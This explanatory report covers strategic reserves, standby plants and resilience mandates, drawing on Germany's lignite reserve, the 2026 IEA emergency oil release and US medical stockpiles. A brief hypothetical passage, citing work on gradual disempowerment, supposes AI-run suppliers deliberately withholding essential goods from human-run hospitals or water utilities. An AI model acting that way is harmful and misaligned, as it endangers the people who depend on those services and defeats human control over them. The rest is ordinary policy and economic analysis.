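# Strategic reserves, standby capacity and resilience mandates for critical supplies

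## How stocks, standby plants and legal duties protect a buyer

Governments and firms use strategic reserves, standby capacity and resilience mandates to keep an essential service going after an outside supplier stops delivering. These arrangements, called buffers, exist for goods such as oil, medicines, ammunition, computer chips and metals, and for the hospitals, power grids and armies that depend on those goods. A buffer can be a stock, production capacity that stands ready, or a substitute that staff have practised using, but it must be arranged before the supply stops.

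A strategic reserve is a stock that its owner holds for emergencies and keeps out of ordinary trade. The goods already exist, so help can begin at once, but it lasts only until the stock runs out. The physical limit on how quickly the reserve can supply goods is its drawdown rate, the fastest rate at which they can leave the store. Many goods also spoil, so their owners have to use and replace them before they expire, a practice called rotation.

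Standby capacity is production capacity maintained for emergencies. It can keep supplying as long as it has workers, fuel and raw materials, but it takes time to start and costs money even in years when nobody needs it.

A resilience mandate is a legal duty to hold stocks, keep capacity, plan for a cut-off or prove that a service can continue. A firm that stores goods for a crisis bears the whole cost of storage, but its customers bear much of the loss in a shortage, so firms tend to store too little without a mandate. A mandate can correct this, but it doesn't produce any goods, and in a cut-off buyers can draw only on the stock that firms actually hold.

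### The basic test

A service gets through an interruption if its time to survive is at least as long as its time to recover. Time to survive is how long the service can run after an input stops, and time to recover is how long it takes to get a sufficient replacement supply.

Suppose a service uses 100 units of an input a day and a cut-off leaves it with only 40 a day. Days of cover are the stock divided by the daily shortfall, so 1,800 units in store would cover the missing 60 units a day for 30 days. If the only replacement is a standby plant that takes 45 days to start, the service has to manage on 40 units a day for the last 15 of those days.

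Another 900 units in store would close the gap (15 days at 60 units a day). Rationing would also close it. If the service cuts its use to 80 units a day, the daily shortfall drops to 40 units, and 1,800 units last exactly 45 days.

Rationing, which looks like the cheaper option, works only if it starts on the first day. If managers wait ten days in the hope that the supplier will resume, they will have drawn 600 units. The remaining 1,200 last another 30 days at the rationed rate, so the store is empty on day 40. To reach day 45 after that delay, managers would have to cut use to about 74 units a day instead of 80.

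If a service needs D units a day, still receives R, and must wait T days for a replacement supply, it needs a stock of at least (D − R) × T. For a service that needs 100 units a day, a stock of 1,800 units lasts 30 days if 40 units a day still arrive, but only 18 days if deliveries stop completely. A figure for days of cover therefore means little unless the assumed shortfall is known. If 40 units a day still arrive but the store can release no more than 50, the stock lasts 36 days, but the service gets only 90 units a day from the first day. A standby plant that starts on time but makes only 30 units a day has not ended the emergency, because it covers only half of the 60-unit daily shortfall.

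In *Adapting to Disruptions*, Amico, Verginer and colleagues (2023) applied a measure close to time to survive to the distribution of opioid painkillers in the United States. They started from the premise that only rationing and substitution are immediately available in a shortage. Higher stocks, spare capacity and new suppliers take money and time, so a buyer has to arrange them beforehand. From shipment records for 2006 to 2014, they reconstructed some 40 billion paths by which drugs reached pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners. They then simulated a halt in the production of one drug, oxycodone, with upstream distributors' stocks at 70 per cent of their maximum.

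After 40 days the final buyers were missing about 6 per cent of what they had ordered, more than three million doses. Amico and colleagues use the term "resupply window" for the latest time at which new supply must arrive before the deficit passes a tolerable level. If 5 per cent is tolerable, the window is 20 days. It grew by up to 80 per cent when distributors accepted substitute products from suppliers they already used. With a tolerable deficit of only 2 per cent, the shortage passed the limit before substitution had time to help, and at 10 per cent, ordinary demand had emptied the stocks by the time the shortage neared the limit. Complete flexibility about substitutes was sometimes worse than none. That pattern makes sense if substitution mostly moves existing goods to the places that lack them, which makes stocks last longer but does not remove the need to resume production.

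### Why a stock cannot replace lost production

The 1,800 units in the example add 60 units a day for a month. Spread over two months they add 30 a day, and over a year fewer than five. A service that has permanently lost 60 per cent of its supply will eventually have only the 40 units a day that still arrive, however much it had stored at the beginning. The store also has to be refilled afterwards. If supply recovers to 110 units a day and the service goes back to using 100, refilling takes 180 days, and the store will be only partly full if supply is cut again during that time.

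In *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience*, Hur, Jang and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit for whole networks of firms. In their model, each firm's production capacity varies randomly from period to period. In the simplest version, it can take any value between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. A firm's output each period is the smallest of its capacity, the demand it faces, and the inputs it has, whether newly delivered or in store. Demand that the last firm in the chain cannot meet carries over to the next period. Critical demand is the highest steady demand that the network can serve without its backlog growing forever.

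If two firms in a row have no storage and each can process half a unit per period on average, together they deliver an average of only a third of a unit. In each period, the firm that can process less limits the output, and the other's extra capacity goes unused. With N such firms in the chain, critical demand is 1/(N + 1), so ten firms deliver one eleventh of a unit.

Storage recovers part of this loss. A firm that receives more than it can process keeps the surplus for periods when deliveries are low. In the simulations, critical demand rose with storage space but never exceeded one half, the average production capacity of the firm that serves the final customers, because storage shifts production from one period to another without adding capacity. Over a long run, a firm's average output equals its average deliveries minus the average amount that overflowed its storage, and the effect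 of its initial stock on that average shrinks toward zero.

Storage is most useful where output is erratic. When Hur and colleagues made production very steady, there was little surplus to carry over, and extra storage space soon stopped helping.

Their results also suggest other ways a buyer might spend the money, such as on steadier output or independent substitutes. In long chains, steadier output raised critical demand more than higher average capacity did. In the two-firm chain, splitting the supplier into w independent suppliers with the same combined capacity gives a critical demand of 3/8 − 1/(24w), which is 0.333 with one supplier, 0.354 with two, and never more than 0.375. The gain is modest, and if the suppliers' output rises and falls together, critical demand stays at 0.333 however many suppliers there are.

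This is a minimal theoretical model with no prices or contracts. Its shocks are random, so a firm that has a bad period may have a good one next. No firm stops permanently or withholds its goods as a strategy. Real cut-offs can be harsher, which makes the limit on what a stock can do more of a constraint.

### Hot, warm and cold: Germany's lignite reserve

If only production can end a shortage, a buyer's protection depends on how quickly a standby plant can start. Hot capacity is already running. Warm capacity is staffed and maintained, so it can be ready soon. Cold capacity is preserved but idle, so a restart begins with finding staff and checking equipment. Warmer plants cost more to keep ready.

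Germany kept a warm reserve of power stations burning lignite, a soft brown coal mined domestically, and the law fixed their start-up times to the hour. The Energy Industry Act, as reproduced by the grid operators' planning site Netzentwicklungsplan (2016), took eight lignite units out of the market in steps between October 2016 and October 2019. Each unit was to spend four years on standby and then close for good. Together they had a capacity of 2.7 gigawatts, around 13 per cent of German lignite capacity according to Modern Power Systems' *Commission clears support for lignite closures in Germany*.

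After a warning from the grid operator, a unit had 240 hours, or ten days, to become ready. Once the operator ordered it to generate, it had 11 hours to reach minimum load and another 13 to reach full output. Going from warning to full output therefore took up to eleven days if the order came as soon as the unit was ready. Before the standby period began, owners had to show that their units could meet the 11- and 13-hour limits, and the law allowed test starts. Under the law, a unit that was still not ready 288 hours after the warning lost all its pay from the 13th day if workplace-safety or emissions rules caused the delay, and 10 per cent of a year's pay if something else did.

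The owners received what their units would have earned in the market, less the short-run costs of generation. The European Commission (2016) put the total at €1.6 billion when it approved the scheme. That is roughly €590 per kilowatt over the four years, but it is only a rough guide to the price of readiness because the same money also paid the owners to close the units.

The reserve's main purpose was to close the plants. Deutscher Bundestag's *Stilllegung von Braunkohlekraftwerken nach dem Entwurf des Strommarktgesetzes im Lichte des EU-Beihilferechts* (2016), a paper by the German parliament's research service, concluded that the real aim was climate protection and that creating a reserve was largely incidental. Germany was already planning a separate capacity reserve, and the researchers saw the lignite units as an extra safeguard on top of it. They expected the units to run very rarely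 because they were a last resort. In the trade press, ICIS's *EU gives green light to German 2.7GW lignite power reserve* (2016) similarly reported that some experts thought the reserve was unlikely to be used before 2020.

By the time of the 2022 gas shortage, three of the eight units had served their four years, which left five. The reserve existed to cover a shortage of electricity, and the law barred the grid operators from selling its output on the market. Germany was now short of gas and wanted coal plants to replace gas-fired power stations day after day, so parliament had to change the rules. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Bereithaltung von Ersatzkraftwerken zur Reduzierung des Gasverbrauchs* (2022), the governing parties' bill of 21 June, proposed to move the five units into a new "supply reserve" from 1 October 2022 to 31 March 2024. The notice period would stay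 at 240 hours. But once the government had declared the gas or electricity supply to be at risk, or could no longer rule out such a risk, the owners would be able to sell power on the market and decide for themselves how to run the units.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid* reports that the European Commission approved €450 million for this second standby period. According to a summary by VLAIO, the Flemish business agency, a first permission to operate could run until June 2023 at the latest, with a possible extension to the end of March 2024. *Konditionspapier Kohleausstieg*, a position paper by the German energy industry association BDEW, records that operators reactivated the lignite units, along with hard-coal plants from another reserve, in the winters of 2022/23 and 2023/24. The reactivation alone does not show how much gas was saved. BDEW also reports that total German lignite generation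 fell by about a quarter in 2023, so the returning units did not reverse the fuel's decline.

The clearest evidence for the value of warm standby comes from coal plants that had closed without it. The bill's drafters considered but rejected reviving them. Most no longer had operating permits, their owners had dismantled essential parts, and a restart would have taken 12 to 24 months on average. A later Deutscher Bundestag paper repeats that the plants could not have returned to service for the winter of 2022/23.

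In the worked example, the service is short of 60 units a day. The buyer needs a stock of 660 units to cover the wait for a standby plant that takes eleven days to start, and 21,900 for one that takes twelve months. The 1,800 units in store are more than enough for the first plant but far too few for the second. Spending on readiness can therefore partly replace spending on storage, and vice versa, so a buyer who doesn't keep a standby plant ready should expect to need a much larger stock.

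### A legal duty to keep fuel at the plant

A standby power station can itself run short of fuel, so the German bill required plants in the grid reserve to keep stocks. This reserve, which the bill covered in addition to the lignite units, is a group of older plants that network operators keep available to stabilise the grid. Coal-fired plants in the reserve would have to hold enough fuel on site for 30 days at full output, and oil-fired plants enough for ten. An additional store elsewhere was acceptable if the owner could bring its contents to the plant within ten days. The plants would have to be ready for continuous operation from 1 November 2022, and their owners would have to prove compliance every month.

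This measure combines all three kinds of buffer by creating a legal duty to hold a stock so that standby capacity can run. The drafters estimated the extra cost at €550 to 600 million for the whole period, which consumers would pay through grid fees. A large share of that was for fuel, which the drafters did not count as lost, since the plants could burn the coal and oil later in normal reserve service and buy less then. This practice, known as rotation, makes a fuel stock cheaper to hold than its initial cost suggests.

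The mandate had two exceptions. Where a site was too small for the required amount, the regulator could accept full bunkers as compliance, even if they held fewer than 30 days of coal. Owners of plants that had started up before 1970 could opt out if they stayed out of the market. Neither exception is unreasonable, but an official who counted every plant under the mandate as 30 days of secure output would have overestimated the buffer.

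### If AI systems ran the supplier

A buyer who compares time to survive with time to recover assumes that replacement supply will come because someone has a reason to produce it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which that reason weakens. They argue that economies serve human needs largely because they depend on human labour and spending. If AI systems took over most of the work and many of the decisions, markets might shift to more profitable AI-focused activity, and some goods that people need could become expensive and eventually unobtainable.

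The following scenario has not happened, and AI-run suppliers, where AI systems make most of the operating decisions, are still largely hypothetical. Suppose such a supplier stopped delivering to a hospital or water utility run by people, either because people had become poor customers or because it was withholding the goods on purpose. Which buffers would keep the service going, and for how long, if the makers of replacement goods were also AI-run?

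## Emergency oil stocks and the release of March 2026

Industrial countries have kept emergency stocks of oil since the 1970s, and in 2026 they drew on them more heavily than ever before. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, tankers almost stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. On 11 March the 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after the first oil crisis, agreed to release 400 million barrels. The members had enough oil for this, but they had difficulty getting it out quickly and held too little of it as diesel.

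### What the 90-day rule requires

Each IEA member that is a net oil importer must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its average daily net imports in the previous calendar year. To assess compliance, the IEA converts refined products into the crude oil needed to make them, makes an allowance for naphtha (a raw material for plastics), and deducts 10 per cent of the stock for inaccessible oil, such as the residue at the bottom of tanks. A country that uses 1 million barrels a day and produces 400,000 therefore needs 54 million barrels after the deduction, or about 60 million in its tanks.

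A stock equal to 90 days of net imports lasts longer than 90 days if only some of those imports stop. A country with net imports of 600,000 barrels a day would need 54 million barrels to meet the 90-day requirement, and that stock would last 270 days if the country lost a third of its net imports. However, IEA members may count oil that companies hold for ordinary business. Refineries need some of that oil to keep operating, so part of the 90 days is not a strategic reserve.

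Each government decides who holds its country's emergency oil stocks. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, the governments of the United States, New Zealand and the Czech Republic own the stocks themselves, while Germany, Ireland and Hungary use a special agency. The United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland require companies such as importers and refiners to hold a minimum amount. Japan combines government stocks with company stocks, and France combines agency stocks with company stocks.

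A company that is short of oil can also buy a "ticket". For a fee, another company, usually a refiner with surplus oil, sets aside a stated quantity for about three months, and the buyer may take delivery in a crisis. The seller can no longer count that oil towards its own obligation. Some countries also keep stocks abroad, under agreements between governments that guarantee access. Tickets save the cost of building tanks, but they mostly reserve oil already in storage. Access to stocks held abroad depends on the other government keeping its agreement.

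When the war began, IEA members held more than 1.2 billion barrels of emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under obligation, according to NACS's *IEA to Release ‘Largest Ever’ Oil Stock Reserve*. The United States had the largest government reserve, though it had no duty to hold one. It was a net exporter in 2024, so the 90-day rule does not currently apply to it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

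### How members decide on a release

Before a collective release, IEA staff estimate how much supply the market has lost, how much oil is in commercial storage and how much more producers could pump at short notice. If the loss is large enough, the executive director consults the Governing Board, made up of senior energy officials from the member countries. According to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, the board has to agree unanimously. The IEA (2013) said this consultation could take as little as 24 hours. Each member contributes roughly in proportion to its oil consumption. High prices alone are not supposed to trigger a release, because they can have causes other than a physical shortage.

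In 2026, deciding whether to release stocks took longer than the release procedure itself. On 6 March, a week into the war, IEA executive director Fatih Birol had no plans for a release. Argus Media's *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet* (2026) reports his view that there was "plenty of oil in the market" and that the problem was logistics. His view had some basis, since the world had entered the war with a large surplus, but refineries in countries such as Japan could not use oil that was stuck in the Gulf. Five days later, all 32 member governments agreed to a release.

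The pledges soon totaled 426 million barrels, according to a country-by-country list from the IEA (2026). The United States promised 172.2 million, Japan 79.8 million, Canada 23.6 million, South Korea 22.5 million and Germany 19.5 million. About 280 million barrels were to come from public stocks and 119 million from company stocks. The other 28 million were to come from extra production in Canada and Mexico, which are not required to hold stocks.

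Governments and agencies sell or lend the oil they hold, for instance by tender. Where companies hold the stock, the government temporarily lowers the amount they must keep, so they can sell the difference. This oil is already at refineries and depots, so it can reach users quickly, but the companies don't have to sell it. Spain had pledged 11.6 million barrels, all from company stocks, and had released 3.7 million by 15 October, according to Dnews' *Ο ΔΟΕ επισπεύδει την αποδέσμευση αποθεμάτων πετρελαίου* (2026). The gap may reflect the government's decisions as much as the companies'.

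### How the United States stores and lends oil

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve keeps crude oil in salt caverns at four sites on the coast of Texas and Louisiana, near many of the country's refineries. The government set it up in 1975 and began filling it in 1977. Its authorised capacity is 714 million barrels, according to *DOE has released 17.5 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Peterson, 2026). Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Can the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Handle Another Major Drawdown* gives a current capacity of about 680 million, a figure from the Government Accountability Office. Peterson's figures imply that the reserve held about 415 million barrels before the release, so it was roughly three-fifths full.

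The U.S. Department of Energy can sell the oil or lend it. After a sale, the government has to find the money to buy replacement oil. In a loan, which the department calls an exchange, a company takes crude now and later returns the same amount plus some extra barrels. The department used loans in 2026 and secured a premium of 24 per cent on roughly the first 80 million barrels.

A company will agree to such a premium if it expects oil to become much cheaper. Suppose oil costs $100 a barrel today. A company that borrows 100 barrels and sells them receives $10,000. If it has to return 124 barrels next year, it breaks even at a price of about $81 a barrel, before transport and interest. In a shortage, oil for immediate delivery often costs more than oil for later delivery, a pattern traders call backwardation. The company may then be able to lock in the lower price at once. The government therefore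 gains less than the number of extra barrels suggests, because it lends oil when it is expensive and gets it back when it is cheap.

### Deliveries fell behind schedule

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026), the energy secretary announced that delivery would start the following week and take about 120 days. Deliveries would therefore average about 1.43 million barrels a day and end in mid-July.

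The release began slowly. Peterson reports that 17.5 million barrels had left the caverns by 24 April, no more than half a million a day. In one week in mid-May, a record 9.9 million barrels went out, according to Reuters' *Record oil draw from US emergency reserve* (2026). Even that week averaged only 1.41 million barrels a day, just short of the average the plan required over four months.

A month later the weekly drawdown was still 9.05 million barrels, according to Reuters' *Oil stocks in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve fall to lowest since 1983* (2026). In the week to 10 July it was down to 3 million, and S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026) put the remaining stock at 316.5 million. The release should have been nearly complete by then, but only about 99 million of the 172 million barrels had left the reserve.

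The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve held 282.2 million barrels at the end of October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). The latest weekly count is 270.458 million, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. That is almost the same as in August 1982, when weekly records began. About 145 million barrels had left the reserve by then, and analysts expected it to drop to about 240 million.

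The contracts caused part of the delay. The department lent the oil in rounds and awarded the last 40 million barrels only in the autumn, after the original delivery period had ended. The condition of the equipment may also have contributed. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) found that the release of 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 had tested the reserve's capabilities. That release took place during a long maintenance backlog, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO warns of aging US SPR risks, urgent need for long-term planning*. GAO wants the reserve's managers to apply what they learned then about its real operating limits.

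The reserve's nominal maximum release rate is 4.4 million barrels a day, three times the rate in the record week and enough to release all 172 million barrels in 39 days. But the actual maximum depends on how full the caverns are, according to the Congressional Research Service. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, told Scripps News that the oil flows more slowly as the reserve empties, like milk from a carton. Analysts disagree about how much more oil the department can remove without damaging the caverns, and many suspect that the stock is already at or near the minimum needed to operate. Much of the remaining 270 million barrels may therefore be unusable in the next emergency.

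### How much of the gap the release filled

About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait before the war. From March to May the average was 2.7 million, about 17 million less, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026).

| | Million barrels a day | Share of the lost flow |
|---|---|---|
| Flow lost through the strait, March to May | 17.3 | 100% |
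| Stated maximum drawdown rate of the US reserve | 4.4 | 25% |
| Release by all IEA members in May | 2.5 | 14% |
| Planned average US release | 1.43 | 8% |
| US release in the record week | 1.41 | 8% |
| US release in the week to 10 July | 0.43 | 2% |

The real shortfall was smaller, because some Gulf oil left by other routes. Saudi Arabia piped more crude to Yanbu on the Red Sea and raised exports from there from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates used a pipeline that ends outside the strait. Even so, Gulf producers had cut their output by at least 10 million barrels a day by mid-March, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026). At 10 million barrels a day, 400 million barrels would cover the shortfall for 40 days. Members released them at a quarter of that rate, so the stock lasted longer but left most of the shortfall uncovered.

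In its pamphlet, the IEA had written that public stocks could supply 4 million barrels a day for a year. It had judged emergency stocks sufficient for the largest disruption up to then, the loss of 5.6 million barrels a day at the peak of the Iranian revolution. The loss in 2026 was nearly twice as large, and the rate of release stayed far below it.

Other stocks and lower consumption had to cover the rest. The world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage when the war began, and by June these stocks had been shrinking by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day, including the emergency release. China, which had stored large amounts beforehand, cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May. World demand in the second quarter was almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. S&P Global estimated that stocks fell faster, by roughly 6 million barrels a day,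 and concluded that they had covered most of the shortfall. But its own total of 440 million barrels in three months is closer to 5 million a day, so stocks and lower demand may have contributed about equally.

The release also slowed when it was needed again. Members had delivered about 164 million barrels by mid-May, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*, and 325 million by early October, according to Xinhua's *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves* (2026). The first half took about two months and the second more than four. A ceasefire collapsed and the strait effectively closed again in early July. Emergency releases slowed that same month, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August.

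On 15 October the Governing Board agreed to speed up deliveries of about 100 million barrels, most of them already promised in March (Schuler, 2026, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*). A month later the IEA announced that 71 million barrels were still to come by the end of February 2027 (Lawler, 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*). The last oil will therefore arrive about a year after the war began. In October members still held roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*).

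### Crude in store, diesel in demand

By autumn the worst shortage was of diesel. Gulf crude exports had recovered to 82 per cent of their pre-war level by October, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). But the Middle East exported only 1.9 million barrels of refined products a day in September, compared with 4.7 million before the war, and attacks on Russian refineries made the shortage worse. Schuler reports that diesel exports from the Middle East and Russia were about 1.3 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier.

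Stored crude can be turned into diesel only if a refinery has spare capacity. Crude made up the entire US contribution and about 70 per cent of all pledges. IEA rules let each country choose between holding crude and refined products, although EU members must hold at least a third of their stocks as certain refined products. Crude is cheaper to store, and a country with many refineries can turn it into whichever products it lacks. Refined products are ready to use even when refineries or ports are out of action.

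Dnews reports that France had proposed releasing 50 million barrels of diesel, but the board settled on just over 20 million. Of the oil still to come after mid-November, 15 million barrels were diesel, enough to replace the missing exports for less than 12 days. The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026) reports that the IEA still called these barrels a "critical bridge" until refineries recovered. In Europe, diesel cost 77 per cent more in mid-November than before the war.

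### What the release did to prices

North Sea Dated, a benchmark price for crude oil, reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, almost four weeks after the members announced the release. This was more than double its pre-war level. The price fell in June on hopes of peace, rose again after the ceasefire failed, and stood at $136 in early October. By mid-November it was about $93. US petrol prices followed a similar course, from a peak of $4.56 a gallon to a low of $3.49.

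These price movements don't show what effect the release had. Crude lost almost a third of its price in the weeks around the October decision to speed up deliveries, but world production had also risen by 5.3 million barrels a day since August. That compares with the up to 100 million barrels over four months, or about 0.8 million a day, that the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had promised. The April peak doesn't show that the release failed, since the price might have gone higher without it.

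To measure a release's effect on the oil price, economists have to estimate what oil would have cost without the extra barrels. That estimate depends on how strongly consumers, producers and private owners of oil respond to a higher price. The IEA says the contribution of earlier releases was "evident at the time", but does not quantify it.

Demand in the second quarter was 4.9 million barrels a day below the previous year's level. Members released 2.5 million barrels a day in May. Without that oil or any replacement for it, consumers would have had to cut back by roughly half as much again, which would have taken higher prices or rationing. Companies and other governments would probably have drawn more from their own stocks, so the release's true effect was smaller. By July, the American release had dropped to 0.4 million barrels a day, and its effect on prices must have been slight.

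### When the oil comes back

The US government promised in March that about 200 million barrels would return to the reserve within a year, at no cost to taxpayers. Oil & Energy's *Of Excursions and Exchanges* records that companies bidding for up to 30 million barrels in April had to return the oil, with a premium, by the following year. The timetable was based on the release being over by July. Companies that signed contracts in the autumn will have had the oil for only a few months by March 2027, so some of it may well be returned later.

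If all the oil comes back, the reserve will hold about 440 million barrels, only two-thirds of its current capacity. Until then, the United States would enter any new crisis with its smallest stock in more than 40 years.

Refilling also adds to demand. Buying 200 million barrels over a year would add 0.55 million barrels a day, which the market could easily supply if production exceeds demand by 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, as the IEA forecasts. But private owners will be restocking too. World stocks at the end of October were 462 million barrels lower than before the war, according to Libnanews' *Oil* (2026), and making up that shortfall would take the entire forecast surplus for four months. The forecast also depends on a further recovery in Gulf exports, and ships in the region were still under attack in November.

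### Do public stocks displace private ones?

Economists have long worried that a public reserve discourages companies from storing oil themselves. Suppose a trader can buy a barrel for $70 and store it for a year for $8. There is a one-in-five chance that a shortage will raise the price to $120; otherwise it stays at $70. The expected gain is a fifth of $50, or $10, which is more than the cost of storage, so the trader stores the barrel. If the trader expects the government to release enough oil in a shortage to hold the price at $105, the expected gain falls to $7 and the trader does not store the barrel, so the public reserve has replaced some private oil.

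One reply is that companies tend to store too little even without a public reserve. Another is that governments can require companies to hold a minimum stock, which the companies can't reduce just because a public reserve exists. But a company may meet part of that minimum with oil it would have held anyway, which weakens the second reply.

The available figures do not show whether public stocks displace private ones. Public stocks rose from 24 per cent of all IEA members' stocks in 1984 to over 37 per cent by about 2011, which could mean that they displaced private oil or simply that governments added more. The large stocks at the start of 2026 do not rule out displacement either. They had built up because production exceeded demand and China was buying, and nobody knows how much companies would have stored without the public reserves.

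The evidence is better on a related worry, that companies stored the released oil instead of using it. Company stocks in the OECD, the wider group of advanced economies to which IEA members belong, fell by 41 million barrels in October, while emergency oil was still arriving. Companies as a whole were therefore not hoarding what governments released.

### Selling oil to lower prices

The other common objection is political: a government that empties a reserve to lower petrol prices for voters may leave its successor with nothing for a real shortage. The IEA insists that its stocks are "not a tool for price intervention", but the US energy secretary described the March agreement as a response to President Trump's "request to lower energy prices". Bob McNally, the founder of the consultancy Rapidan Energy, told Scripps News that the Biden administration had released too much in 2022, when the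 war in Ukraine disrupted supply less than the market first feared.

The objection has less force in 2026. The physical loss of supply was the largest on record, and a release that eases a shortage will lower prices whatever the motive. Requiring unanimity also gives some protection, since one government cannot release the joint stocks on its own to help it win an election. But unanimity does not stop a member from using its own reserve, since members may draw on their stocks for domestic crises and need only inform the IEA.

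Sales to raise money are harder to defend. Congress has directed the Energy Department to sell roughly 170 million barrels for revenue, about as much as the American release of 2026, and unlike loans, these sales bring no oil back. The United States buys and sells oil on a world market, and its drivers paid more for fuel in 2026 even though the country was the world's largest producer. Supporters of the sales can still argue that a net exporter needs a smaller reserve, and the Congressional Research Service accepts that the stock could arguably be adequate on that basis.

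GAO has asked Congress to pause non-emergency sales, require a long-term plan and give the reserve its own source of funding. *GAO Confirms NTUF Warnings on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, by the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a group that campaigns for lower public spending, counts about 93 million barrels that existing laws still require the department to sell. Selling them before the borrowed oil is returned would shrink a reserve of 240 million barrels to less than 150 million, well below the level at which many analysts already doubt that it can work properly.

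## Medical stockpiles and vaccine plants kept ready

Medical goods are harder to stockpile than crude oil, which keeps for years in a salt cavern. Many expire within a few years, and nobody knows in advance whether the next emergency will call for antibiotics, masks or a vaccine that does not exist yet. Governments prepare by storing finished goods and ingredients, as the United States does in its Strategic National Stockpile, and by paying manufacturers to keep vaccine plants available, as the European Union has done since 2023.

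### How officials choose what to store

Congress founded the stockpile in 1999 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and later widened its purpose to cover any public health emergency. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, has managed it since 2018.

Choosing goods for the stockpile starts with an annual review, according to GAO's audit *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). Experts from several departments score each product on five criteria: how critical it is in an emergency, how many threats it works against, how well it works, how easy it is to maintain, and how readily staff can use it. They base the target quantity on a scenario, using, for example, the number of people who would need treatment after an attack.

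Purchases are made about three years after the inventory on which they are based. The 2016 review covered the inventory of March 2016, was ready in May 2017 and guided spending in fiscal year 2019. ASPR then reorganised the expert group, and nobody carried out the reviews due in 2017, 2018 and 2019. For fiscal years 2020 to 2022, which included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, officials based purchases on an old review and instructions from ASPR's head. When the reviews resumed, ASPR's staff wrote them with little outside advice and assumed unlimited budgets and manufacturing capacity, so the resulting lists of gaps give officials little help in deciding which to fill first.

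ASPR has since acted on all three recommendations in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). It adopted new procedures in June 2024, and in its reports to Congress it now ranks the threats and shows what current funding can buy.

### Why anthrax and smallpox took most of the money

From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, the health department committed about $4.8 billion to goods for the stockpile, not counting COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that, about three-quarters, went to goods for anthrax and smallpox. Storage, transport and staff cost another $1.6 billion, about a third as much as the goods.

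Part of the cost of a medical stockpile comes from replacing expired products. An anthrax vaccine lasts four years and an antiviral pill for smallpox lasts seven. Unless tests show that a batch will last longer, ASPR has to replace a quarter of its stock of that vaccine each year, on average, to keep the stock the same size.

The other reason is that these products have almost no other buyers. The 2016 review named five products that the government should keep buying to keep their production lines active. Four of them were for anthrax and smallpox, all from one manufacturer whose main customer was the US government, and they cost $1.7 billion over the seven years. The government was therefore paying partly to keep a plant running, as governments do with ammunition makers in peacetime.

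In July 2021 the stockpile contained most of the types of product that the 2016 review had recommended, but less than the recommended quantity of most of them. The exact gaps are secret, and an ASPR official told GAO that closing them would cost billions of dollars more each year. For fiscal year 2022 the administration estimated that it needed $1.8 billion to maintain the stockpile and add products newly developed with federal money, but Congress provided $845 million.

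Whether anthrax and smallpox deserve so much money is a matter of judgement. An attack with either is unlikely but could kill many people. Public money adds most where private stocks don't exist, and no pharmacy chain would stock these vaccines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), the United States has enough smallpox vaccine for a nationwide campaign, and some of it proved useful in the 2022 mpox outbreak. But money spent on replacing these products could not be spent on ordinary goods such as masks, which are easy to buy in normal times but run out when everyone wants them at once.

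### Letting vendors hold and rotate the stock

A government can avoid paying for expired goods by having a supplier hold the reserve. Under a vendor-managed contract, the government pays the supplier to keep an agreed quantity in its warehouse, and the supplier rotates the stock by selling the oldest units to its ordinary customers.

This only works if the ordinary market is large enough. If a drug keeps for 24 months and hospitals insist on at least 12 months of remaining life, every unit has to leave the reserve within 12 months. A vendor that sells a million doses a month can therefore rotate a reserve of up to 12 million. If the government wants a reserve of 50 million, about 38 million doses a year will find no buyer.

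The Congressional Research Service reports that the stockpile needs more of some oral antibiotics for an anthrax attack than vendors could sell in time. The health department ended all its vendor contracts in 2017 because it found them too expensive or of too little help in preparing for emergencies.

It returned to them during the pandemic, but mostly for other purposes. Of nearly $1.1 billion in vendor contracts in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, about 60 per cent paid for packing and distributing vaccination kits, and much of the rest paid for looking after ventilators. Only one contract, worth $2 million, involved rotating a drug with a short shelf life. ASPR officials told GAO that having a vendor rotate that drug made sense because it was expensive and expired quickly. Masks and gowns are cheaper and last longer, so paying a vendor to rotate them generally costs more than it saves.

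In 2022 ASPR also lacked the legal power to sell goods from the stockpile, so it could not rotate stock itself by, for example, selling masks to hospitals a year before they expired. Finland and Switzerland require companies that trade in medicines to hold reserve stocks, which they can sell and replace in the normal course of business.

The remaining option is to keep goods longer. Since 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has tested samples from federal stocks and extended the expiry date of batches that are still stable. An extension covers only the batch tested, kept in identical storage conditions. As of September 2023, states and hospitals with their own stocks could not use this testing programme.

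### From the warehouse to the patient

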